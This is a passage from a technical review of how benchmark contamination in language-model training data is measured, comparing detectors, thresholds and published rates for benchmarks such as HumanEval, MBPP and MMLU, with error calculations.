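Singh and colleagues compared four scores, all based on runs of at least eight tokens that an item shares with the corpus. N-gram match is the share of the item's 8-grams that occur in the corpus. Token match is the share of its tokens that lie inside such an 8-gram. Token extend, which Meta used for Llama 2, lengthens each match in both directions, allowing a few substituted tokens, and then counts the tokens covered. Longest match, which Singh and colleagues introduced, extends matches the same way but counts only the tokens in the longest one.

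Suppose an item is 50 tokens long. In one case, a web page contains 40 of those tokens in a row. In the other, five unrelated pages each contain a different run of eight tokens. With no substitutions allowed, the scores are as follows.

| Score | One run of 40 tokens | Five separate runs of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | 77% | 12% |
| Token match | 80% | 80% |
| Token extend | 80% | 80% |
| Longest match | 80% | 16% |

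Token match and token extend don't distinguish a near-complete copy from a collection of stock phrases. N-gram match does in this example, but it still adds up fragments from different places, so an item made of many common phrases can get a high score. This happens often in benchmarks built from templates and in maths word problems, where a phrase such as "to make every square inch of the" is common on the web and has nothing to do with the answer.

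### Results for the Llama 1 corpus and the Pile

Singh and colleagues tested the scores on 13 benchmarks and seven models: four of Meta's Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. RedPajama imitates the Llama 1 corpus, so the Llama results are the closest this method comes to an estimate for RedPajama. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the search covered the question together with the correct answer.

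The table shows for how many of the seven models each score produced a statistically significant gain.

| Benchmark | N-gram match | Token match | Token extend | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
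| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| COPA, SIQA (social situations), DM Contest (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the best score and threshold for each benchmark, the method marked an average of more than half the items as contaminated for 8 of the 13 benchmarks when checked against the Llama 1 corpus. For the Pile, the rate was around 50% or higher on four benchmarks. The estimated gains from contamination for the 65-billion-parameter Llama model were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, most gains were between about 2 and 8 points.

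These effects are much larger than developers had reported. According to the overview by Singh and colleagues, Meta's report on Llama 2 put the gain at no more than about 3 points on HellaSwag and parts of MMLU, and found none on HumanEval or Big Bench Hard. Singh and colleagues attribute such results partly to overly strict settings. On PIQA, for example, 67.9% of the items share at least one run of eight tokens with the Llama 1 corpus, but only 33.8% share a run of ten, and the items missed by requiring the longer run contributed to the gain. Ignoring runs that occur only once or a few times in the corpus had a similar effect. Allowing substitutions made almost no difference, because it raised the contamination scores without changing the order of the items much.

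The thresholds that produce these rates are low. For MMLU and the largest Llama model, the threshold is 0.08, so a question shorter than 100 tokens counts as contaminated if it shares a single run of eight tokens with the corpus. The 80% cut-off that Xu and colleagues use for dirty items is far stricter. A high rate from one method and a low rate from the other can both be correct for the same data because the methods count different things.

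Under this definition, overlap that doesn't raise scores doesn't count. Up to about half of COPA and SIQA matched something in the corpora, but no model did measurably better on the matched items. For SIQA, which has some 1,900 questions, this is fairly good evidence that the overlap didn't raise scores. The evidence is much weaker for COPA, because the set Singh and colleagues used has only 100 questions. If half of them are clean, a gain would have to be around 10 points or more to be significant. Elazar and colleagues found every item of COPA's separate test set in RedPajama, so a benchmark can have a contamination rate of 100% under one definition and no reportable rate under another.

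### A different rate for each model

Under this definition, the contamination rate depends on the model as well as the corpus. For GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the most lenient searches of the Pile marked up to about 90% of a benchmark as contaminated, but none of the three Pythia models did significantly better on the flagged items. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the matches as false positives, though they acknowledge that the models may have been too weak to benefit. A stronger model trained on the same text might benefit, which would raise the rate.

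The Llama models differ in this way on GSM8K. One question asks how many wheels will be left over after Henry has assembled 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The longest match in the training data is a passage about a different number of "cars and 73 motorcycles", which gives the question a score of 0.115. The chosen thresholds are 0.12 for the two smaller models and 0.10 and 0.11 for the two larger ones, so the question counts as contaminated only for the larger models. The larger models answered it correctly and the smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but larger models are also better at arithmetic, and we can't tell from one question which explanation is right.

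Larger models don't always gain more from contamination. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, the larger Llama models gained less than the smaller ones, probably because they already did well on the clean items. The best threshold varies less across models on the same benchmark (standard deviation 0.02) than between benchmarks (0.1). Still, a developer can't apply this definition directly to clean a corpus before training, because it requires the trained model's scores.

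### How later reports have used it

Meta's Llama team adopted this approach early. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it chose the threshold for each benchmark that showed the largest significant score gain across three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | EPG, 8B model | EPG, 70B model | EPG, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
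| WorldSense (spatial and logical puzzles) | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU were among the benchmarks with too much overlap for an estimate, which Singh and colleagues list as one of the limits of their method. This limit is serious for code benchmarks because they contain many common idioms.

The Big Bench Hard figure may overstate the effect of contamination. A gain of 41 points with 95% of the items flagged means the largest model scored about 43 points lower on the remaining 5% than on the flagged items. The benchmark has roughly 5,000 questions in 23 tasks, so 5% is about the size of one task. If the clean set consists mostly of one or two hard tasks with unusual wording, the 41-point gain mainly reflects the difference between tasks and is weak evidence of contamination.

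Other developers still use fixed thresholds. *HRM-Text* (2026) uses the 20% and 80% cut-offs from Llama 2 and reports an effect only if the differences are significant in four overlapping subsets of the benchmark. On DROP, its one-billion-parameter model scored 82.3 overall and 81.1 on the clean items, an estimated gain of 1.2 points. The report's smaller model showed no significant effect. *IronLLM* compares scores on original and cleaned benchmarks and finds differences of less than 2.5 points in most cases, with some scores rising slightly after cleaning. By Singh and colleagues' argument, such small differences are reassuring only if the benchmark was cleaned with a good rule.

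Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) also use the term "estimated performance gain" for a number they didn't measure. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, they searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, flagged 13.8% of them, and reported an estimated gain of 4 points. They calculated it as accuracy × contamination rate × 0.4, citing ConTAM. This has the form $p \, (A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}})$, but they fixed the difference in brackets in advance at 40% of the model's accuracy instead of comparing flagged items with clean ones. Their statement that removing contaminated items would lower STEM accuracy by about 5.4 points is therefore an assumption.

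### Whether the flagged items are just easier

A model may do better on flagged items because it saw them in training or because they are easier. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that difficulty had little effect on whether a CodeForces problem had a semantic duplicate. The link between difficulty and duplication probably varies by benchmark.

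CodeGen-NL's results on the HumanEval items that match StarCoderData suggested that difficulty accounts for part of the gain. The Pythia results of Singh and colleagues also suggest this. All three Pythia models had a significant gain on HumanEval, although the Pile, their training data, is older than the benchmark. They also had a significant gain on Big Bench Hard, which dates from 2022, though some of its questions may be based on older material.

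Those gains may arise because HumanEval problems with common phrasing are easier, or because the Pile contains similar code from which the models learned something useful. The second would be ordinary learning, and Singh and colleagues say that training text which helps a model generalise should not always count as contamination. A rule chosen for its effect on scores can't separate such learning from memorisation of test items.

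They accept that the comparison is correlational, and say the proper test would be to remove the contaminated text and retrain the model. That would be expensive, and it would need large models because the effects vary with model size. They also warn against trying rules at random, since that could turn up one that merely finds easy items. Their method is meant for rules that plausibly detect copying. Finally, they doubt that a rule that finds easy items would work across many benchmarks.

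The last reply isn't very convincing. In many benchmarks, easy questions may well use common wording, which matching on short runs of eight tokens easily picks up. It also doesn't help much that the same rule works for many models, because an easy item tends to be easy for all of them.

On HellaSwag and PIQA, a model's answer is whichever ending it gives the highest probability. Singh and colleagues point out that this favors endings made up of familiar phrases, even if the phrases come from unrelated pages, and they question whether such matches should count as true positives. The reported gains of 10 points or more on these two benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how the models are scored.

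Some later studies have changed the training data as well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tests a way of selecting training text. It first rescores its models without the matched items, then removes the overlapping documents and retrains. The advantage it investigates remains in both cases. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) instead adds translation test sets to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

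### Choosing the largest effect

Singh and colleagues use the same items to choose the threshold and to measure the gain. If they try dozens of combinations of rule and threshold, some will show a larger gain than the true one by chance, and they will tend to pick those. Choosing the threshold on half the items and measuring the gain on the other half would avoid this, although half of HumanEval is only 82 problems.

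They reduce the problem by dividing the gain by its standard error, and by plotting the gain against the share of items flagged, which shows whether it rises steadily or jumps at a single threshold. Their standard error is too large because it treats the clean items as a separate sample. Those items are part of the full benchmark, so the two accuracies tend to move together. With half the items flagged at random, the gain would vary only about 70% as much as the formula implies. A significant result at a threshold fixed in advance would therefore be stronger evidence than its z-score suggests, but this doesn't correct the size of a gain chosen because it was large.

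Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested the procedure on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same training data, except that one had also seen some benchmark items between 1 and 256 times. They then drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and used the largest z-score to choose which items to drop. If the procedure works, the contaminated model's accuracy on the remaining items should match the clean model's accuracy on the whole test set. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, with and without this correction.

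| Contaminated items | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | HellaSwag, uncorrected | HellaSwag, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 5.2 |

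On HellaSwag, the correction made the estimate worse in every case except the one with hard items, and PIQA showed the same pattern. The procedure usually marked about 60% of the items as contaminated, twice the true share.

The test isn't quite fair to Singh and colleagues, because Wei and colleagues replaced n-gram overlap with a score based on the probability the model assigns to the text of the question and its answer. A model usually assigns a higher probability to the correct answer if it can answer the question, whether or not the item was in its training data. The score is therefore more likely than n-gram overlap to flag items that are simply easy for the model.

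Better detection wouldn't fix the MMLU result for easy items. The procedure flagged 32% of the items, close to the true 30%, and the detection score separates heavily repeated items from unseen ones almost perfectly. But the model would have answered the easy items correctly anyway, so contamination had barely raised its accuracy. Dropping the flagged items left a harder test, and accuracy fell about 15 points too low. With hard items, contamination inflated accuracy by about 29 points, and dropping the flagged items removed only about half of that. These errors imply an estimated gain of roughly 14 or 15 points in both cases, although the real gain was close to zero for easy items and about 29 points for hard ones.

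Wei and colleagues propose that developers add a few test items to the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate the detector. They also use a second language model to estimate whether the model being tested would have answered each flagged item correctly without having seen it.

### Comparing like with like

*ConStat* (2024) also looks for signs of contamination in scores, but tries to remove the effect of difficulty. It uses a second benchmark similar to the first, such as a reworded version, and fits a function to reference models' scores on both to correct for any difference in difficulty. A model that does much better on the original benchmark than this function predicts is likely to be contaminated. The result applies to a whole benchmark and doesn't depend on searching the corpus, so it doesn't give the share of items that are contaminated.

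*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' scores on each item with their scores on a paraphrase of it. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the original suggests that the model memorised the published wording. Averaging this difference over many models identifies items whose scores suggest contamination, without comparing easy items with hard ones.

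This comparison works only if the paraphrase is exactly as hard as the original, which is difficult to guarantee. When Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals and 67.7% on the paraphrases, while four of the other five models did worse on the paraphrases. The comparison would also miss much of the overlap that Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues count, because a model trained on several rewordings of a problem may do equally well on the original and on a new paraphrase.

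## Why published rates for the same benchmark differ

Three teams have searched the Pile for HumanEval and reached very different results, which can all be right because the teams looked for different things. Xu and colleagues report a contamination rate of 0%, and Riddell and colleagues report 12.2%, or 20 of the 164 items. Singh and colleagues list HumanEval among six benchmarks with substantial contamination. They show its exact share only in a chart, but they say in the text that four benchmarks have rates of around 50% or more.

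### HumanEval and MBPP in the Pile

| Study | Text searched for | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | problem statement | at least 80% of its 50-character substrings occur in the corpus | 0% | 0% |
| Riddell and colleagues | reference solution | a program with a similarity score of 100 | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | problem statement | a shared run of tokens, if such runs go with higher scores | substantial | none |

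Two studies can disagree about whether a task is contaminated, without either being wrong, because they search for different text. One HumanEval task is to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. Riddell and colleagues counted it as contaminated because they found at least ten perfect matches for the reference solution, Euclid's algorithm in three short lines of Python, in the Pile's GitHub files. Xu and colleagues searched for the problem statement and counted the task as clean. They could hardly have found the statement in the Pile, since it is a docstring that OpenAI published after the Pile came out.

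Eight HumanEval items have ten or more perfect matches in the Pile, and Riddell and colleagues print one match for each. Six of the printed programs do the same job as the reference solution, such as adding two numbers or joining a list of strings, but two don't. One of those two compares the sizes of two differences, when the task is to multiply the last digits of two numbers. Some of the 20 matches may therefore be false, but probably too few to bring the rate near zero.

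The gap comes partly from the match rule as well as the field searched. The reference solution for adding two numbers, `return x + y`, has only 12 characters. A rule based on 50-character substrings can't match a text that short, so Xu and colleagues would have missed it even if they had searched for solutions. Differences in corpus coverage don't explain the gap, because Riddell and colleagues found more contamination while searching only the GitHub files, about 8% of the text Xu and colleagues searched.

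Singh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both searched for HumanEval's problem statements, but their results differ because they required different amounts of the statement to match. Singh and colleagues' thresholds for the three Pythia models are between 0.10 and 0.12, so a 130-token prompt counts as contaminated if about 13 to 16 of its tokens occur in a row somewhere in the corpus. For a 60-token prompt, a run of eight is enough. Eight tokens often come to fewer than 50 characters, which is too short to count as a match under Xu and colleagues' rule. Only one HumanEval item reaches even the 20% mark that Xu and colleagues use for "suspicious".

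The third definition also depends on model scores. We can see how this affects a rate by using the accuracies Riddell and colleagues report for Pythia-12B on each benchmark, before and after removing the matched items. The last two columns below show the estimated performance gain (EPG) and the z-score that Singh and colleagues use to choose a threshold, both calculated from those accuracies.

| Benchmark | Similarity score | Item rate in the Pile | EPG, Pythia-12B (points) | z |
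|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 12.2% | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval | above 90 | 15.9% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| HumanEval | above 80 | 29.9% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| MBPP | 100 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MBPP | above 90 | 6.9% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MBPP | above 80 | 11.4% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

For HumanEval, the loosest cut-off has the largest z-score, so choosing it would raise the contamination rate from 12.2% to 29.9%. For MBPP, no cut-off has a z-score near the usual significance threshold of about 2, so there would be no rate to report. Singh and colleagues also found a significant gain in scores for HumanEval but not for MBPP in their own search of the Pile, although they matched problem statements rather than solutions. The two studies differ much more on contamination rates than on the effect on scores.

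Careful studies likewise give rates for MBPP in the Pile of 0%, 3.6% or many times higher, depending on what they count as contamination. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items, though 16 of the 500 problem statements (3.2%) are suspicious. The 18 solutions with a perfect match (3.6%) include very common functions, such as one that finds the smallest number in a list. The most lenient settings that Singh and colleagues tried flag far more, up to about 90% on the benchmarks where the Pythia models showed no gain.

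### The choices that move a rate

Most pairs of published rates differ in several respects, so it is hard to say which one caused the gap. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because the researchers usually change one setting and keep the rest. Every row of the following table except the first is a comparison within a single study.

| Choice | Case | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
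| Field searched | HumanEval in the Pile | problem statement: 0% | solution: 12.2% |
| Match rule | PIQA in the Llama 1 corpus | any shared run of 10 tokens: 33.8% | any shared run of 8 tokens: 67.9% |
| Threshold | LiveCodeBench in an early-2025 crawl | 80% of substrings: 0% | 20% of substrings: 21.4% |
| Part of the corpus | HumanEval in Nvidia's Nemotron post-training data, by embeddings | safety data: 0% | chat data: 4.3% |
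| Search depth | CodeForces in Olmo 3's training data | closest text only: 28.4% | up to 100 texts per dataset: 75.9% |
| Corpus version | SQuAD in Common Crawl | snapshot 2025-05: 2.7% | snapshot 2025-08: 33.0% |
| Denominator | 104 MBPP matches in StarCoderData | all 974 problems: 10.7% | 500 test problems: 20.8% |

Rates also depend on whether a study requires more than one field to match. In the early-2025 crawl, only 64% of the contaminated questions that Xu and colleagues found came with the correct answer, so requiring both question and answer to match would have cut the number of contaminated items across all their benchmarks by about a third.

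Two studies can compare the same unit of text and still report different rates because they require different amounts of it to match. Under OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, an item counts as contaminated if at least one of three random 50-character substrings matches. If half of an item's substrings occur in the corpus, the chance of a match is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Xu and colleagues would call the same item suspicious and leave it out of the rate. Each of the 64 suspicious MBPP items in DCLM-baseline has at least 20% of its substrings in the corpus, so OpenAI's rule would flag each one with a probability of at least 49%. That implies a rate of roughly 7% or more for MBPP, compared with the published 0.4%.

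Published rates also depend on the size of the text compared. Zhou and colleagues confirmed three HumanEval duplicates by comparing whole files, while Riddell and colleagues found 31 matches by comparing passages.

**Corpus version.** The SQuAD figures come from two Common Crawl snapshots taken about three weeks apart. The rate for OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, also rose between them, from 14.6% to 30.2%, but GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8% and ARC-Challenge from 11.9% to 4.0%. These changes seem to reflect the different selection of pages in each snapshot rather than a trend. One site that hosts a benchmark can change the result by hundreds of items. Several SQuAD questions also share each reading passage, so one copied passage marks all of them as contaminated. A rate for Common Crawl therefore means little unless the snapshot is specified.

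**Denominator.** For MBPP, Zhou and colleagues divide by all 974 problems, Riddell and colleagues by the 500 in the test set, and Spiesberger and colleagues by the 257 in the cleaned-up test set. Changing the denominator isn't enough to convert one rate into another. The 10.7% in the table is Riddell and colleagues' count divided by 974. It would be correct only if there were no matches for the other 474 problems, which Riddell and colleagues didn't search for.

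A deep search of a small sample of the corpus and a shallow search of a large one could give the same contamination rate, and neither would be a good estimate of what a deep search of the whole corpus would find.

### Four detectors on the same data

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, which describes a cybersecurity model from Cisco, has the best available comparison of match rules. It compares four detectors on several post-training datasets. For HumanEval in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023, the contamination rates are 0% by exact match, 0% by n-grams, 58.5% by embeddings and 12.8% after a check by a language model.

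The exact-match detector looks for the whole benchmark item word for word. The n-gram detector flags an item if a training text matches more than half of its tokens, using a sliding window of eight tokens. The embedding detector requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The appendix first gives a range of 0.75 to 0.95, but the developers raised the lower limit to avoid false matches. A language model then checks the pairs that the embedding detector finds.

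The embedding detector flagged 96 of HumanEval's 164 problems in Alpaca, and 21 of them remained after the check. The developers give an example, from a security benchmark, of a pair that passes a cosine threshold of 0.75. The benchmark question asks what security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with `==`. The training text explains the difference between `==` and `===` in JavaScript. The two texts share a topic and some vocabulary, but the training text doesn't answer the question.

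The developers say this check covered a subset of the high-similarity matches. If they left some pairs unchecked and didn't count them, 12.8% is too low even by their own definition.

The results for the other datasets show that the detectors don't differ by any constant factor.

| Post-training dataset | Exact match | N-grams | Embeddings | After the language-model check | Share of embedding matches kept |
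|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46.3% | 46% |
| Tülu 2 | 0% | 0% | 76.2% | 23.8% | 31% |
| WizardLM Evol Instruct | 0% | 0% | 71.3% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 58.5% | 12.8% | 22% |
| Open-Platypus | 0% | 0% | 57.3% | 1.8% | 3% |
| OpenOrca | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 16% |

Changing the detector also changes how the datasets rank. By embeddings, WizardLM is more contaminated than Alpaca and more than twice as contaminated as OpenOrca, but after the check it has the second-lowest rate in the table. So multiplying an embedding rate by a typical fraction won't correct it, and a ranking of datasets by contamination holds only for the detector that produced it.

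The two columns of zeros may partly reflect earlier filtering. One of the Tülu 3 examples the developers print comes from a component whose name includes "heval_decontaminated", which suggests that somebody had already filtered it against HumanEval. If that filter used string matching, another string search would find nothing there.

The n-gram detector also seems to miss copies. Open-Platypus openly includes problems from the MATH benchmark, and the exact-match detector found 97.8% of MATH there, but the n-gram detector found only 42.8%. An exact copy should easily satisfy a rule that requires only half of the tokens to match, so perhaps the search divided the training texts into chunks that cut through the problems. Whatever the reason, the n-gram zero for HumanEval in Alpaca is weak evidence, although the exact-match zero isn't affected.

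All of these datasets are for post-training. Alpaca's 12.8% shows how much the choice of detector affects the measured rate, but it is not an estimate of HumanEval's rate in RedPajama, the Pile or any other pre-training corpus.

### Equal rates that don't agree

Two studies can also report the same number without confirming each other. For example, Yang and colleagues and Riddell and colleagues both found matches for 31 of HumanEval's 164 items (18.9%) in data connected with StarCoder.

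| | Yang and colleagues | Riddell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Stack | StarCoderData |
| Amount searched | 4 GB sample | 60.4 GB of Python |
| Method | embedding search, then a language-model judge | edit distance, then a plagiarism detector |
| A match means | the same problem, copied or reworded | a program with a score of 100 |
| HumanEval items matched | 31 | 31 |

The corpora are related, but The Stack had not been through StarCoderData's benchmark filter. In StarCoderData itself, Yang and colleagues found 26 items (15.9%), which is the figure to compare with the 31 that Riddell and colleagues found. But Yang and colleagues searched only a 2.4 GB sample, about 4% of the amount that Riddell and colleagues searched. With the same coverage, the judge might well have found many more items than the plagiarism detector, and the two studies' counts would no longer be close.

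The two studies may also have found different problems, even though their counts are equal. Two lists of 31 problems from a benchmark of 164 could overlap completely or not at all, and two random lists would share about six. Riddell and colleagues have released the files from their matching pipeline, which should be enough to identify their 31 problems. Yang and colleagues have released their detection tool, but their paper prints only examples of their matches. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two lists, so the extent of the overlap is unknown.

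A second pair of equal figures is even easier to confuse. Yang and colleagues found 21 HumanEval items (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, while the 21 in the Cisco comparison were in Alpaca, a different collection of general instructions.

We should expect some published rates to match by coincidence, because a benchmark with 164 items has only 165 possible rates, and most published ones are in the lower part of that range. The rate 15.9%, or 26 items, appears at least three times. Yang and colleagues report it for StarCoderData and for a set of Python exercises, and Riddell and colleagues report it for programs in the Pile with a similarity score above 90.

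### What a comparable rate has to state

For StarCoderData, one sentence could give most of the necessary information: "For 31 of HumanEval's 164 items, the reference solution matches a program with a score of 100 among the item's 500 closest passages in 60.4 GB of Python." This gives the benchmark, field, matching rule, threshold, search depth, amount of data searched and denominator, but it would still need the exact version of the corpus.

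Few published rates come with all of this. Yang and colleagues, for example, don't report the search depth for their code corpora. If a rate depends on model scores, readers also need to know which model produced them. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the percentage contaminated, the estimated gain and the chosen threshold, along with a plot of the gain at other thresholds if there is room. They also advise checking the flagged items by hand.

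A list of the flagged items, with each one's score and best match, would be even more useful, and for HumanEval it would have at most 164 rows. Readers could then apply a stricter or looser threshold, change the denominator, or check whether two studies had flagged the same problems.

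## How large the errors in these estimates are

Most published contamination rates are single percentages with no error range. Even with an agreed definition of a match, a rate can be off because the benchmark has few items, the search covered only part of the corpus, the judge made mistakes, or one website contained most of a test set. The studies publish enough counts to estimate each error roughly. The intervals, probabilities and corrections below are new calculations from those counts.

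### Few items

Yang and colleagues matched 14 of HumanEval's 164 items in their sample of RedPajama, a rate of 8.5%. A standard way to put a range around such a share is the Wilson interval, which still works when the count is very small or zero. If a search matches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

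| Benchmark and text searched | Items matched | Rate | 95% interval (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, RedPajama sample | 14 of 164 | 8.5% | 5.2% to 13.8% |
| HumanEval, StarCoderData sample | 26 of 164 | 15.9% | 11.1% to 22.2% |
| HumanEval, The Stack sample | 31 of 164 | 18.9% | 13.6% to 25.6% |
| HumanEval, DCLM-baseline | 0 of 164 | 0% | 0% to 2.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), January 2025 crawl | 3 of 30 | 10.0% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
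| MMLU, DCLM-baseline | 277 of 1,000 | 27.7% | 25.0% to 30.6% |

Fourteen of the 164 HumanEval problems have a match in that sample. This count has no sampling error, and it is the figure a developer needs to judge whether a HumanEval score is suspect. The intervals apply only if the problems represent a wider set of tasks, in which case the same search would probably match between 5% and 14% of short Python problems in general. That wider reading is shaky because OpenAI's staff wrote the problems by hand rather than drawing them at random from a larger set.

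For MMLU, by contrast, Xu and colleagues searched for 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions, so the interval indicates a likely range for the contamination rate among the rest.

Small benchmarks also make comparisons between corpora weak. The Stack's sample has matches for five more HumanEval items than StarCoderData's, which has 26. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if all 26 also match in The Stack, so that only five items differ between the corpora. Even then, if each of those five were equally likely to match in either corpus, all five would match in the same one by chance one time in sixteen.

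Some errors come from sources other than sampling. For GSM8K in the January 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues report 5.5% in their main results and 76 of 1,000 questions (7.6%) in their appendix, while their *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists 5.0%. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because any two samples of 1,000 from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions share at least 681, so their rates should rarely differ by more than about one point. Something else, perhaps the benchmark file or the search code, must have changed and moved the rate by more than two points.

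### Searching part of a corpus

A search of a sample misses every match outside the sample. If an item has $m$ matching texts scattered at random through a corpus, each has a chance of $1-f$ of falling outside a random sample that covers a fraction $f$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

Yang and colleagues searched a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, all of it from the GitHub part. The sample is about 0.3% of the whole corpus, which Elazar and colleagues measured at 5,602 gigabytes. The GitHub part supplies about 5% of RedPajama's tokens, and if its share of the bytes is similar, the sample covers about 6% of that part.

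| Matching texts in the corpus | 0.3% searched (RedPajama) | 1% searched (Olmo 3 pre-training data) | 6% searched (RedPajama's GitHub part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 25% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The column that applies to RedPajama depends on where the matches are. The last column probably applies to a HumanEval solution that people copy between GitHub repositories, in which case the search would have found most items with several dozen copies. The sample provides no information about matches on web pages or in Stack Exchange answers.

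Duplicate documents raise $m$, though usually not by much. Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the Pile's documents belong to 64.6 million groups of identical texts, or about two per group. A second copy raises the chance that a 1% sample includes a text from 1% to 2%. A few texts are far more common, such as a template that occurs 213,900 times in RedPajama, and a sample of almost any size would contain them.

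The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many files in The Stack match the benchmark. The sample was 4 of the corpus's 7,831 gigabytes, or 0.05%. For a random sample that small to match 31 of the 164 benchmark items, each item would need about 410 matching files in the full corpus if all had equally many, and an uneven spread would require a higher average. That comes to at least 67,000 files in a corpus that BigCode published a year after the benchmark. (Measured by number of files instead of bytes, the sample is 0.09% of the corpus, and the average falls to about 230.) That many leaked copies seems unlikely, so either most of the matches are ordinary exercises that programmers wrote independently, or the sample was not random.

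The 1% column applies only to Olmo 3's pre-training data, because *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched all of the post-training data and could find any CodeForces match there. A CodeForces problem with ten matches in the pre-training data and none elsewhere had a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Even a page that the pre-training mix repeats seven times has only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample.

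The number of matches for a typical item is uncertain. An early version of the paper estimates that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem, which would be 140,000 of the 350 million texts compared. A later appendix gives a figure between tens and a hundred, which presumably includes only the duplicates found among the few hundred closest texts. If the larger estimate is even close to right, sampling hardly affects the MBPP rate, because even a tiny sample would contain matches for every problem. CodeForces problems have only a few known duplicates each, so the unsampled 99% of the pre-training data matters much more for them.

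The share of benchmark items matched in a sample is a lower bound for the whole corpus if the matches are real and a search of the whole corpus would still find them. A search with a fixed depth can miss some of them in the larger corpus. The sample must also come from the corpus in question. A match in the raw Stack, for example, is weak evidence about a version that has since been through a benchmark filter.

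This does not apply to the document rate. A random sample contains matching and non-matching documents in roughly the same proportion as the whole corpus, so its document rate can be too high or too low but has no systematic bias.

### Mistakes by the judge

A language-model judge makes two kinds of mistake. It accepts some pairs that don't match (false alarms, at a rate $\alpha$) and rejects some that do (misses, at a rate $\beta$). If a share $p$ of the pairs are real matches, the share that the judge accepts is

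$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

CodeAlpaca is the simplest case, because Yang and colleagues checked only the single closest text for each HumanEval item. Their judge accepted 21 of 164 pairs, or 12.8%. It made no mistakes in their test on unchanged items, so it accepted none of the 100 random pairs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. Assuming the judge misses 1% of true matches, the corrected figure is 9.6% with that false-alarm rate and 12.9% with no false alarms.

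Because of the same uncertainty, a low measured rate could consist entirely of false alarms. Yang and colleagues found matches in FLAN for 76 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, again with one candidate per question. A false-alarm rate of 0.54% would produce all 76. A test on 100 random pairs is far too small to rule that out, and random pairs are also easier to judge than the candidates in a real search.

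False alarms accumulate with more candidates per item. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an item with no real match still gets marked with probability

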